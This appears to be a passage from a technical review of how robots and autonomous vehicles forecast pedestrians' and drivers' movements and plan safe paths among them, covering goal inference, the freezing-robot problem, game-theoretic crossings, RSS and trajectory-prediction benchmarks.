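Ghose and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooks with 30 recipes, which gave 870 possible switches from one recipe to another. Some cooks never switched, some switched and made no mistakes, and some switched and made a mistake at one step in ten. When a cook switched, the method identified the new recipe sooner than the three methods it was compared with, and the cook and robot wasted fewer steps. In a single demonstration on a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt in the glass instead of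 the blender. The main comparison method did not detect it until the last step.

This is good evidence that robots should model changes of goal explicitly, but weak evidence about how people change their minds, because a program decided when nearly all the switches happened. The method also requires a complete list of recipes and strict turn-taking, and it assumes that nobody repeats an action. It took two to five seconds to choose each action, which is acceptable in a kitchen, but a pedestrian would walk 2.6 to 6.5 metres in that time.

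### Plans that involve a body

Most goal-inference models represent a person as a point on a map. This is often enough to predict which exit someone will choose, but a route can also depend on the person's body. Someone in a wheelchair will take a ramp if the shortest route has steps. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) gives the person a simplified body and models the weight and stability of the objects around her.

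The GenEA model plans at three levels. It chooses actions such as picking up a block or jumping, works out the movement of each joint with some random error, and simulates what gravity does to the objects. It applies the same exponential rule as noisy rationality, so the probability of a complete plan falls exponentially as the energy of its movements rises.

Shah and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements in three experiments, each with 60 participants. A correlation of 1 would mean the model's ratings rose and fell exactly in line with participants' average ratings.

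- In the first, people saw a builder's opening move and judged which of two block structures the builder intended, or saw the result and judged which move had come first. The correlation was 0.88.
- In the second, they judged whether a builder had used one hand or both. The correlation was 0.93.
- In the third, they rated how hard it would be for someone to cross a row of platforms. The correlation was 0.91.

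GenEA matched people's ratings better than simple rules of thumb, a standard robot planner that didn't simulate gravity, and ChatGPT 5.0, a vision-language model that newer ones have since overtaken. Simulating gravity clearly helped, since both people and GenEA rated light wooden platforms as harder to cross than stone ones, while the planner without gravity rated them the same.

The results support noisy rationality as an account of how people interpret one another, but do not establish that people act this way, because the participants judged pictures of an imaginary agent and nobody compared the model with the actions of a real builder or walker. Shah and colleagues also supplied the exact positions of the objects, which a robot would have to work out from its cameras.

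### The objection that human errors are systematic

Noisy rationality treats each mistake as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object that people make the same mistakes repeatedly. In their example, a man can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, yet he takes A four days in a row. Anyone watching would expect A on the fifth day. A noisily rational model that already knows his destination still predicts B, because his past choices have no effect on the forecast:

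P(next action | current situation, all past actions) = P(next action | current situation)

A hospital robot would make the same error with a nurse who always passes it on the left, even when there is more room on the right.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the objection on records of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. In all three kitchens, the noisily rational model predicted players' moves no better than random guessing. This failure is serious because the players' task was clear and the model had been given the right goal.

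Their solution is to apply the exponential rule to whole habits, which they call policies, instead of to single choices:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the policy)

Suppose the man habitually takes either A or B, follows his habit nine days in ten, and B is better by 1. With β = 2, the probability that A is his habit starts at 0.12. It rises to 0.55 after he takes A once and to 0.92 after he takes it twice. In the cooking game, Laidlaw and Dragan's version of this model adapted to a player in under three minutes. It predicted moves nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of other people playing in the same kitchens. It still assumes that people are close to optimal, so it would not help much with someone who is badly lost.

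Risk produces another kind of systematic error. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked people to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 if it stood but fell four times in five, so it averaged 21. In the laboratory, people built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. No value of β can reproduce this, because a noisily rational person never chooses the worse of two options more than half the time.

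Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. People value a gain R at R^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so large gains count for less than their face value. Losses can weigh more heavily than gains, and small probabilities can seem larger than they are. With α = 0.5 and undistorted probabilities, a person values the stable tower at √20, or about 4.5, and the unstable one at 0.2 × √105, or about 2.0. Under the exponential rule, the person is then more likely to choose the stable tower.

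With this model, the robot got in people's way less often, and they finished sooner. But only ten people took part, and six had already used the same robot. The robot also knew the points and the chance of collapse, which it would rarely know on a street. The model's extra parameters make it easier to fit to chance patterns when data are scarce.

An online survey of 30 people by Kwon and colleagues raised the same issue in driving. Each participant imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light, with a fine for returning the car late and a $500 ticket for running a red light. Most chose to stop even when the light turned red only 5 per cent of the time, although accelerating was better on average. Kwon and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. Some drivers may instead have valued obeying traffic lights more than the researchers assumed in their scoring, in which case the mistake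 was in Q rather than in the drivers' choices. Both explanations lead to the same forecast for an autonomous car waiting to turn across the drivers' path, but they would lead to different forecasts at a junction where no law was involved.

Other researchers explain mistakes by the limits of human planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models a person who plans only part of the way ahead, acts, and then plans again. In one puzzle, where the goal is a coloured gem, a character picks up one key and then goes back for another. The model first rates the yellow gem as the more likely goal, then switches to the blue one when the character turns back. The standard noisy-rationality model handles this badly because it treats undoing one's own work as a fairly likely accident. The new model's guesses were closer than the standard model's to those of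 human observers, though only eight people took part in the comparison.

People can infer someone's goal without identifying the mistakes that person makes. In follow-up work, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), observers noticed that something had gone wrong in 70 to 81 per cent of the cases with a mistake. They correctly identified mistaken actions only 20 per cent of the time, but still inferred goals accurately.

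*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes a smaller change, which is to let β vary with the situation. A pedestrian could then have a high β in a straight corridor and a low one at a confusing junction. This captures where people make mistakes, but not which ones.

The objection refutes the claim that errors are random, but not goal inference itself, since all of these replies still explain behaviour by goals. The evidence for them comes from games, puzzles, questionnaires and a tabletop task, and does not show how much they would improve a two-second forecast of someone's movement on a pavement.

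### What the person has seen or believes

Many apparent mistakes are sensible actions based on different information. Suppose exit A is locked, and the robot knows this but a visitor does not. She will walk to A. If the robot calculates Q from its own map, it will treat each of her steps as an error or as evidence that she is going somewhere else.

A model can avoid this by including what she has seen or believes as a hidden state, meaning a fact that the robot cannot observe but can estimate. The usual framework is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and revises it after every observation:

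new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, robot's action) × old belief in s

The sum covers every earlier state s that could have led to s′. The robot then chooses the action with the best average result over all possibilities. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe several planners that treat a pedestrian's intention this way.

The robot can estimate whether a person has noticed it in a similar way. Suppose it starts out 70 per cent sure that a woman has seen it. If she has, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will slow down in each half second, and otherwise a 10 per cent chance (both figures are invented). If she keeps walking at the same speed, the probability that she has seen the robot falls to 51 per cent after half a second and 32 per cent after a full second. The POMDP planner would therefore brake, whereas a constant-velocity model would make the same forecast throughout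 because her speed has not changed.

Kwon and colleagues' framework also accounts for what the person expects the robot to do. She may anticipate its action and choose her own accordingly, as a regular visitor to a hospital might. Or she may have no idea what it will do and treat all its actions as equally likely, as a new patient might.

These models depend on how reliably the robot's measurements indicate a person's hidden state. A man whose face is turned towards a delivery robot may be looking at the shop window behind it. If the robot treats this as a sign that he has seen it, it may go ahead when it should wait.

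They also take a lot of computation. With two possible exits and two states of attention, each person has four possible hidden states, and ten people together have more than a million combinations. A planner can treat each person separately and track only 40 possibilities, but it then ignores how people affect one another.

### Learned predictors

Engineers can build a predictor by training a neural network on many recorded movements until its forecasts resemble what people did next. They do not have to decide what is in a person's mind, and whatever the network learns about goals or attention remains implicit in its parameters.

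Many recent predictors use a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. A typical design works as follows:

1. The network turns each person's recent track, and each piece of the map, into a list of numbers.
2. It updates each list using the others. A mechanism called attention gives each of the others a weight proportional to exp(q·k / √d), where q and k are lists that the network computes for the two items, q·k measures how well they match, and d is their length. A cyclist who is about to cross a woman's path can thus affect her forecast more than one who is riding away.
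3. It produces a fixed number of possible futures, often about six, each with a probability. In a joint forecast, every future contains a path for everyone in the scene.
4. In training, engineers compare the futures with what happened. They adjust the network to move the closest one nearer to the real paths and to give it a higher probability.

Joint forecasts matter wherever people take turns. Suppose a nurse and a porter reach a narrow door together, and each goes first half the time. Separate forecasts give each a 50 per cent chance of entering now, so a robot that multiplies them will predict a collision a quarter of the time. A joint forecast gives a 50 per cent chance that the nurse goes first and a 50 per cent chance that the porter does, with no collision in either case.

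The main weakness of learned predictors is that they learn movement patterns specific to the places where engineers recorded the data. Schöller and colleagues trained networks on four scenes and tested them on a fifth. In the recordings from outside a hotel, most people walked up or down the image, while in the other scenes most walked across it. Even without being given a map, the networks had learned to predict sideways movement, which made their forecasts at the hotel worse. Those networks date from 2019, before the transformer designs described here. Larger and more varied recordings reduce the problem, but a robot may still enter a building unlike any in its data. If the recordings contain no robots, the network also cannot learn from them how people behave around one.

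Goal-based models have an advantage here because an engineer can add a new exit to the list without collecting more data. However, the two approaches differ only in degree. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that if engineers let a large neural network learn Q as well, goal inference becomes equivalent to imitating recorded behaviour and loses this advantage.

A short list of predicted futures can also omit what the person actually does. A child who drops a toy may turn and run back for it, but if that is rare in the data, all six futures may leave it out. Their probabilities still add up to one, so a planner that relies only on them will assign zero probability to the child's actual path.

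## Planning safely when the model of a person may be wrong

Any forecast of a person's behaviour can fail to include what the person actually does, so a robot needs a margin for error. If the margin is too wide, the robot has no path left to take. Engineers can free up some space by assuming that people will make way, but then the robot may hit someone who does not.

### The freezing robot problem

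In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the freezing robot problem. Once a crowded environment becomes complex enough, a cautious planner classifies every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops.

Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. The robot rules out a band half a metre wide around each of them. It widens each band by half a metre per second on either side, because it is less sure where they will be later on. After t seconds, each person blocks

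width = 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × t metres

If each of them is walking one metre from a wall, the bands do not overlap, and together they cover all 4 metres after 1.5 seconds. A robot moving at 1 metre per second towards people walking at 1.3 metres per second would meet them at about that moment if it started 3.5 metres away. It therefore finds no path past them and stops. A robot half a metre wide has no room to pass after one second.

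Better forecasts would make the bands grow more slowly, and many engineers have tried to solve the problem this way. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that it cannot work in general. He imagines a robot that knows exactly where everyone will walk and looks for the path with the lowest cost:

cost = c(robot's path, person 1's path, …, person n's path)

The cost c combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions, and the people's paths are fixed. Each extra person can only reduce the free space, so the lowest possible cost tends to rise as the crowd grows. Four people walking abreast could block the corridor, even if any of them would turn a shoulder to let the robot through. Accurate forecasts help in a sparse crowd but fail above a certain density.

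These forecasts are perfect only as descriptions of what people would do if the robot had no effect on them. A forecast that included their reactions to the robot would show them turning their shoulders. Trautman's argument is therefore about leaving out those reactions, and it does not show that prediction is useless.

Freezing can also be unsafe, because a robot with no clear path may swerve widely instead of stopping. One of Trautman's robots hit a cafeteria wall while trying to make way for people.

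### Predicting people and the robot together

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to forecast everyone's movement jointly, with the robot as one of the group. The method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate forecast for each person, which gives a probability to every smooth path she might take. It then multiplies these forecasts together and reduces the weight of any future in which two parties come close:

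P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × … × P(person n's path)

The factor ψ is itself a product, with one term for every pair at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

In this term, d is the distance between the two parties, h sets how far they keep apart, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness counts. With h at 0.5 metres and α at 0.99, a moment when two people are 1.5 metres apart keeps 99 per cent of its weight, while a moment when they are 0.25 metres apart keeps 13 per cent.

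The robot searches for the most probable set of paths for itself and the people around it, then follows its own path from that set. In the corridor, a future in which both people edge towards the walls and the robot passes between them can now be more probable than one in which they all collide. The path that seemed blocked is now open because the forecast includes the possibility that people will move for the robot.

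Trautman also considered letting the robot choose any path and then predicting how people would react to it. He rejected this simpler option because it amounts to assuming that everyone will give way, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint forecast, both people and the robot give way.

However, a robot using the joint forecast still relies on people to help avoid collisions. Trautman argues that observation eventually corrects a mistaken expectation. If a woman keeps walking straight, the evidence that she will not move aside eventually outweighs the robot's initial assumption that she will, and the robot goes round her.

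That correction takes time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot starts with a 90 per cent probability that she will cooperate. In each half second, a cooperative person has an even chance of continuing straight, while an uncooperative one always does. If she keeps walking straight, the probability that she will cooperate falls to 82 per cent after half a second, 69 after one second and 53 after a second and a half. It drops below 50 per cent only after two seconds, by which time she and the robot are 4.6 metres closer together, so a robot that first sees her 4 metres away will reach her before then.

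How much cooperation a robot initially assumes therefore affects safety, and engineers should base that assumption on how often people actually make way. Trautman's trial in a university cafeteria supports assuming that people are fairly cooperative, because a planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best one.

### Planning on the robot's influence

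A robot can go further and choose its actions for the reactions they will produce. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, did this for a car among human drivers. They observed that a car that only stays out of other drivers' way tends to be defensive and hard to read. Their planner solves one optimisation inside another:

robot's plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

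driver's response u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the current situation, u_R and u_H are the actions of the robot and the driver, and R_R and R_H are the rewards that each tries to maximise. For every plan it considers, the robot works out the driver's best response, then scores the plan and response together. It gets R_H from inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward that best explains recorded human driving.

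Suppose a robot car wants to merge in front of a woman in the next lane. If it merges, her reward is −1 for braking and −100 for hitting the car, so she brakes. The robot's reward is −1 if it merges and she brakes, −5 if it waits for a later gap and −1,000 if they crash. A planner that assumes she will hold her speed predicts a crash, so it waits. The nested planner predicts that she will brake, so it merges.

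That choice depends on her having seen the car. If there is a probability p that she has not, merging is worth

−1 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

With these invented numbers, merging beats waiting only when p, the fraction of drivers who are not paying attention, is below 0.004. A planner that always assumes the best response will merge even when p is higher.

Sadigh and colleagues' planner produced several manoeuvres nobody had programmed. The autonomous car blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and it backed up slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first. Their user study suggests that such actions change how people drive.

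The same planner can reduce its uncertainty about a driver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version in which the car tests a driver's attention or driving style by moving, for example by inching forward at a junction. If the driver slows, the car goes; if not, it has moved only a few centimetres. This works well for an inattentive driver at a junction, where inching forward carries little risk, but less well on a motorway, where drifting towards the next lane is itself dangerous.

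The driver is also trying to predict the car, which could lead to an endless chain of each predicting the other's predictions. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) describes how engineers avoid this by treating the encounter as a leader-follower game, in which the car acts first and the driver sees what it does. The calculation is still so heavy that each car in that work accounts for its influence on only one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a driver who responds again at every time step. To keep the computation manageable, its planner first solves a simplified long-term game, then uses the solution to guide a detailed plan for the next few moments.

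A planner that uses people's reactions may also exploit them. In the merging example, the robot saves 4 by imposing a cost of 1 on the woman. Engineers can add her inconvenience to the robot's own costs. If they multiply it by five, merging is worth −6 and the robot waits.

### The crossing game

People can use the robot's reactions in the same way. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses road crossings as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does.

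The table below shows one version with illustrative payoffs in seconds, the pedestrian's first and the vehicle's second. Whoever waits loses five seconds, and a collision is as bad as losing 1,000.

| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −5 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |

If the pedestrian thinks the vehicle will fail to stop with probability q, crossing is worth −1,000q to her and waiting is worth −5, so she crosses only if q is below one in 200. If human drivers fail to stop one time in 100, crossing is worth −10, so she lets the driver go first. If she knows that an autonomous vehicle always yields, q is zero and she steps out every time. The vehicle cannot do better by driving on, because yielding is worth −5 to it and a collision is worth −1,000, so it never moves if somebody steps out every five seconds.

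A careless driver can therefore get through where a careful autonomous vehicle cannot. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) notes that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, which an autonomous vehicle cannot do. He imagines city centres in 2050 where pedestrians cross at will and traffic barely moves. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could give the streets to pedestrians.

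A pavement robot is in an even weaker position than a car because it is slow and light. If bumping into one is only as bad as losing 20 seconds, stepping in front of it is worth −20q, where q is the probability that it fails to stop. A pedestrian would then step in front of it even if it failed to stop one time in five.

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed a similar game for a cyclist at a zebra crossing, also with payoffs they chose themselves. In front of an autonomous vehicle, the cyclist always rides across. In front of a human driver, the game has a solution in which both sides choose partly at random. The driver stops 97 per cent of the time, yet the cyclist still gives way 94 per cent of the time, because riding across when the driver doesn't stop is so dangerous.

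They also tested a law that takes priority away from people on foot or on bicycles and always fines them 15 for crossing in front of a stopped vehicle. Under this law, giving way is the cyclist's best choice whatever the vehicle does. This result depends on the fine being certain. If the police caught one offender in ten, the expected fine would be only 1.5, and a cyclist who gained more than that by crossing would still cross.

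The argument also assumes that pedestrians can tell which vehicles are autonomous, as Yvkoff (2016) points out in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. Volvo had planned not to mark the autonomous cars in a pilot scheme, which would leave pedestrians guessing. If only half the cars on a street always yield and a pedestrian cannot tell which ones, q in the example above is one in 200, the level at which crossing stops being worthwhile. The vehicle must also have room to brake. The game shows what people could gain by stepping out, but their behaviour on real streets also depends on habit, manners and the law.

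### A vehicle that does not always yield

A vehicle that sometimes refuses to give way could avoid being blocked. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tried this with a real vehicle, using a model called Sequential Chicken. Every half second, the vehicle chooses between full and half speed, assuming that the pedestrian is making a similar choice. In the model's solution, both choose partly at random. Each becomes more likely to slow down as they approach each other, but there is always a small chance that neither will, which gives the pedestrian a reason to yield some of the time.

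Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. The pedestrian ended up going first in 57 per cent of the recorded moments of conflict, so the vehicle was not always blocked. The vehicle's program treated a collision as equal to losing 100 seconds. People behaved as if it were equal to losing only three, but Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions in real traffic.

They suggest that people were avoiding an intrusion into their personal space more than a collision. If so, a robot could discourage people from blocking it by coming uncomfortably close, without any real risk of hitting them. But the participants also had good reason to feel safe, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a passenger could cut its power at any moment. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the people involved said they had been deliberately testing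 whether the passenger would react.

The experiment shows that the method can run on a real vehicle, but at this speed it cannot show what people would do in front of a car. A company using the method would also be knowingly accepting some chance of collision, which would be hard to defend after an injury. Creeping forward may be an acceptable compromise for a slow, light pavement robot.

### Learning when the forecast is unreliable

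Instead of relying on cooperation, Fisac and colleagues assume that the person will not react to the robot at all, which makes the robot fully responsible for keeping clear. To keep the robot from freezing, they make it cautious only when its recent forecasts have been wrong.

Their method reuses β, the reliability setting in the noisy-rationality formula, to measure how well the robot's model explains a person's behaviour. If a person steps around a spill that the robot has not detected, the detour is rational, but the robot should still lower β because its model doesn't account for the spill.

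Suppose the robot expects a woman to go left because its model rates going left as better by 1. It considers β = 2 (a reliable model) and β = 0.2 (an unreliable one) equally likely. She goes right. The probability of that step is 0.12 if β is 2 and 0.45 if β is 0.2, so Bayes' rule gives

P(β = 2 | she went right) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.45) = 0.21

The probability of β = 0.2 rises to 0.79, and the forecast widens:

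| Steps to the right so far | Probability that β = 2 | Forecast chance that the next step is to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

The last column cannot exceed 0.5, however many steps she takes to the right. Lowering β spreads the forecast out but does not move it towards her true destination, so the robot keeps both sides clear when it only needs to keep one clear. If the robot's list also includes her true destination, it can update its estimates of β and the destination together and make a better forecast.

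The robot then rejects any plan if the probability that it would end up in the same place as the person exceeds a threshold, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1 per cent. If the robot actually collided with 1 per cent of the people it passed, it would hit two people a day when passing 200. The threshold is tolerable only because the robot keeps replanning and normally moves away long before the predicted collision.

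The method also treats the risk of a whole path as the risk at its most dangerous moment, which can underestimate the total. A path with ten moments at 0.9 per cent each passes the 1 per cent test, although its total risk would be 8.6 per cent if the moments were independent. Fisac and colleagues reply that the moments are not independent, because a person's position changes smoothly, and that replanning corrects any underestimate. Both points are reasonable, but the 1 per cent figure is still not a strict limit on the risk of a whole path.

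Fisac and colleagues tested the method by simulating a small drone among 48 recorded walks by 16 people. When people walked round a spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than drones with a fixed high or low β. When people headed for an unknown destination, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. Adjusting confidence can therefore improve safety and save time, at least among people who cannot react to the drone.

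This kind of forecast used to be too slow for a fast robot with several people around it. Lu and colleagues report that their graphics-processor version is 300 times faster than their own unoptimised code on an ordinary processor. It is about 29 times faster than optimised code on the ordinary processor, taking 0.008 seconds instead of 0.229 to forecast ten steps ahead for one person. A walking person and a robot moving at 1 metre per second come 55 centimetres closer in 0.229 seconds, but only 2 centimetres closer in 0.008. With five people in the room and 21 possible destinations, the rate fell to 11 forecasts a second.

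Even with faster forecasts, the robot became too cautious and froze around several people, because their predicted positions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues fixed this by assigning a very low probability to fast movement by anyone standing still. This frees up space but also removes protection against someone who suddenly sets off at speed. They saw some near-misses during the experiments, which they attribute to tracking errors and mistakes in the model of people. People also often adjusted their movements to the robot, which the forecasts did not allow for.

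### Planning for everything a person could physically do

Reachability analysis does without probabilities. The robot calculates every position that a person could reach in a given time, and it plans as if she might be at any of them. In the simplest version, this is a circle around her:

radius = maximum speed × time

In a confined space, a robot cannot plan to stay outside the circle of positions a person could reach for more than a short time. A person in the middle of a 4-metre-wide corridor who can move at 2 metres per second could reach either wall within one second. Engineers therefore often require only that the robot can always stop before anyone could touch it.

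Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to respond and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.85 seconds and 0.7 metres to stop. In that time a person can cover 1.7 metres, so the robot must slow down whenever somebody ahead is within 2.4 metres. At 0.5 metres per second, the necessary distance is only 0.8 metres, so the robot can still get through a crowd, but only slowly.

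If the assumptions about the person's top speed, the robot's brakes and its measurements are correct, the guarantee holds regardless of her intentions, her habits or whether she has seen the robot. It does not prevent every contact, since she can still walk into a stationary robot. The robot must also allow for people it cannot see, such as a child behind a parked van.

The drawback is much greater for cars. A woman standing on the pavement 2 metres from a car's path could be in front of the car in one second if she moved at 2 metres per second. A car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 23 km/h or less. It would have to slow to that speed for every pedestrian near the kerb, on streets where other traffic travels at 50 km/h.

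Fisac and colleagues use the same mathematics for a narrower purpose: to calculate how far wind and imperfect controls could push the drone from its planned path. They add that margin to the region the drone keeps clear. The worst-case guarantee therefore covers the drone's own movements, while the forecast of the person remains probabilistic. Lu and colleagues suggest adding such margins to their robot to deal with the near-misses.

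### Planning for what is reasonably foreseeable

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a compromise between forecasting and planning for the worst. A car using RSS prepares for other road users to behave badly, but only within stated limits. For example, it assumes that the car in front may brake hard but will not stop instantly.

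The best-known part of RSS is a formula for the minimum following distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The formula combines three distances:

- **v_r ρ + ½ a ρ²** is how far the rear car travels during its response time ρ if it starts at speed v_r and, at worst, accelerates at rate a throughout.
- **(v_r + aρ)² / 2b** is how far it then travels while braking at b, the least braking that it promises to apply.
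- **v_f² / 2B** is how far the front car travels from speed v_f if it brakes at B, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The minimum safe distance between them is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 26 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need to stay 40 metres back. Assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared therefore shortens the gap by 14 metres for every car in the queue.

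If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 28.5 metres, and with only 26 it will hit the front car. RSS guarantees only that a car will not cause a collision, under its own definition of causing one, so the car could still be in a collision. If all the cars on a road followed the rules and kept within the limits, they would not collide.

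RSS has similar rules for cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility. Under one of them, a car must give up its right of way if doing so would avoid a collision. This is sensible, but a pedestrian who knows the rule can make any car that follows it give way.

IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, covers how to choose limits for models such as RSS. For a set of common traffic situations, it lists the kinds of assumption a developer must make about what other road users might reasonably do, including how fast they might travel, how hard they might brake and how long they might take to respond. It does not set the values, so two companies can both follow the standard while one allows for a pedestrian who runs and the other only for one who walks briskly. The standard applies only to road vehicles, so the maker of a pavement robot has to decide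 for itself how fast a child might run out of a doorway.

### Guarantees, assumptions and lost time

The methods promise different things, and all of them depend on the robot having detected the person in the first place.

| Method | What it guarantees | What must be true | Cost in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prediction | Nothing strict; it finds a likely way through | People do their share of the avoiding | Low, even in crowds |
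| Nested optimisation | Nothing strict; it finds the best plan if people respond as modelled | People notice the robot and respond as modelled | Low, though others may lose time |
| Confidence-aware prediction | An approximate limit on the probability of collision | The robot's possible goals and values of β cover what people do | Moderate, and higher when people surprise it |
| Reachability analysis | The robot is stationary before anyone can touch it | The limits on people's speed and the robot's braking are correct | High near people |
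| RSS | The car does not cause a collision, as RSS defines it | Others stay within the foreseeable limits | Moderate, depending on the limits |

A robot that can do only limited harm may not need the strongest safety guarantee. If it weighs 30 kilograms and moves at walking pace, it can reasonably rely on some cooperation from people when this keeps it from blocking a corridor. A car at 50 km/h can kill a pedestrian who fails to cooperate, so its engineers should not let her safety depend on her stepping back.

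Engineers can also combine the methods. A planner that assumes people will cooperate chooses the path, while a separate check based on RSS or reachability brakes the robot whenever the plan would violate a hard limit. The robot then benefits when people cooperate but does not rely on their cooperation to stop in time.

The check brings back some of the freezing, however, because a planner that predicts people will make way often steers the robot toward gaps that the check blocks. If the check stops a robot for ten seconds in each of 200 daily encounters, the robot loses about 33 minutes a day. Engineers can shorten the delay by giving the planner the same limits as the check, so that the robot slows down early instead of driving up to a gap and stopping.

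## Tests on recorded crowds and in simulation

Before putting a robot among people, engineers can test its forecasts on recordings of pedestrians and its planner in a simulated crowd. Neither test puts anyone at risk, but simulated people react only as programmed.

### How a recorded test works

Researchers show a model the first part of a person's recorded track and compare its forecast with what she did next. In the standard pedestrian test, the model sees eight positions covering 3.2 seconds and forecasts the next 12, covering 4.8 seconds. Two scores measure the result:

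average displacement error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

final displacement error = dₙ

Here dₜ is the straight-line distance between the predicted and actual positions at step t, and n is the number of steps. In the example below, a model predicts that a woman will keep walking straight, but she slows and veers left. Positions are in metres.

| Step | Predicted position | Actual position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
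| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0) | (1.0, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0) | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.5 |

The average displacement error is 0.3 metres and the final displacement error is 0.5.

Both scores treat an error the same whether the woman veered into the robot's path or away from it. They can also hide rare failures. If 95 people in 100 walk straight and five turn, a model with errors of 0.2 metres for those who walk straight and 2 metres for those who turn averages 0.29 metres. A second model with errors of 0.15 and 2.5 metres averages 0.27, so it scores better despite being worse at predicting the people most likely to surprise a robot.

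Many researchers have a model make 20 forecasts for each person and score only the one closest to the path the person took, as *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) does. This is reasonable up to a point, because a person at a junction might go either way and a good model should predict both. But a robot has to act before it can tell which of the 20 is right. Schöller and colleagues' constant-velocity model had a final error of 0.83 metres with one forecast. When they made 20 forecasts by randomly varying the direction, the error fell by a third, to 0.56 metres, although they had added no information about pedestrians.

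### What the recordings contain

The two most common pedestrian datasets, ETH and UCY, contain about 41 minutes of recordings and 1,950 people. Researchers divide them into five scenes, train a model on four and test it on the fifth. The table gives the sizes of these and some larger datasets, from *Social robot navigation* (Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Place | Amount | Recorded from |
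|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | University and hotel in Zurich | 25 minutes | Fixed camera above |
| UCY | Campus and outside a shop | 16 minutes | Fixed camera above |
| Stanford Drone | University campus | 5 hours | Drone |
| ATC | Shopping mall | 92 days | Fixed sensors above |
| JRDB | Indoors and outdoors | 64 minutes | Robot |
| SCAND | Indoors and outdoors | 8.7 hours | Robot |
| HuRoN | Five offices | 75 hours | Robot |
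| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 5.5 hours | Car |
| Waymo | San Francisco, Phoenix and elsewhere | 570 hours | Car |

Scores on different datasets are not always comparable. For example, errors on the Stanford recordings are in pixels instead of metres (*TSCA-Net*, 2026).

The overhead recordings show crowds with no robot to react to. They also give the model a clear view of everyone, whereas a robot on the ground loses sight of people who walk behind others.

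Recordings made from a robot do include reactions, but only to that robot on the route it took. If it passed a man on the right and a new planner would have passed him on the left, the recording cannot show what he would have done. Driving datasets have the same limitation, and they record reactions to cars. SCAND also comes from a single city and may reflect how people walk there, as Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*.

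### Constant velocity against neural networks

Schöller and colleagues found that a constant-velocity model matched or beat the neural networks of 2019. The table shows the errors behind this finding, in metres, with one forecast per person.

| Model | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RED (neural network) | 0.44 | 0.91 |
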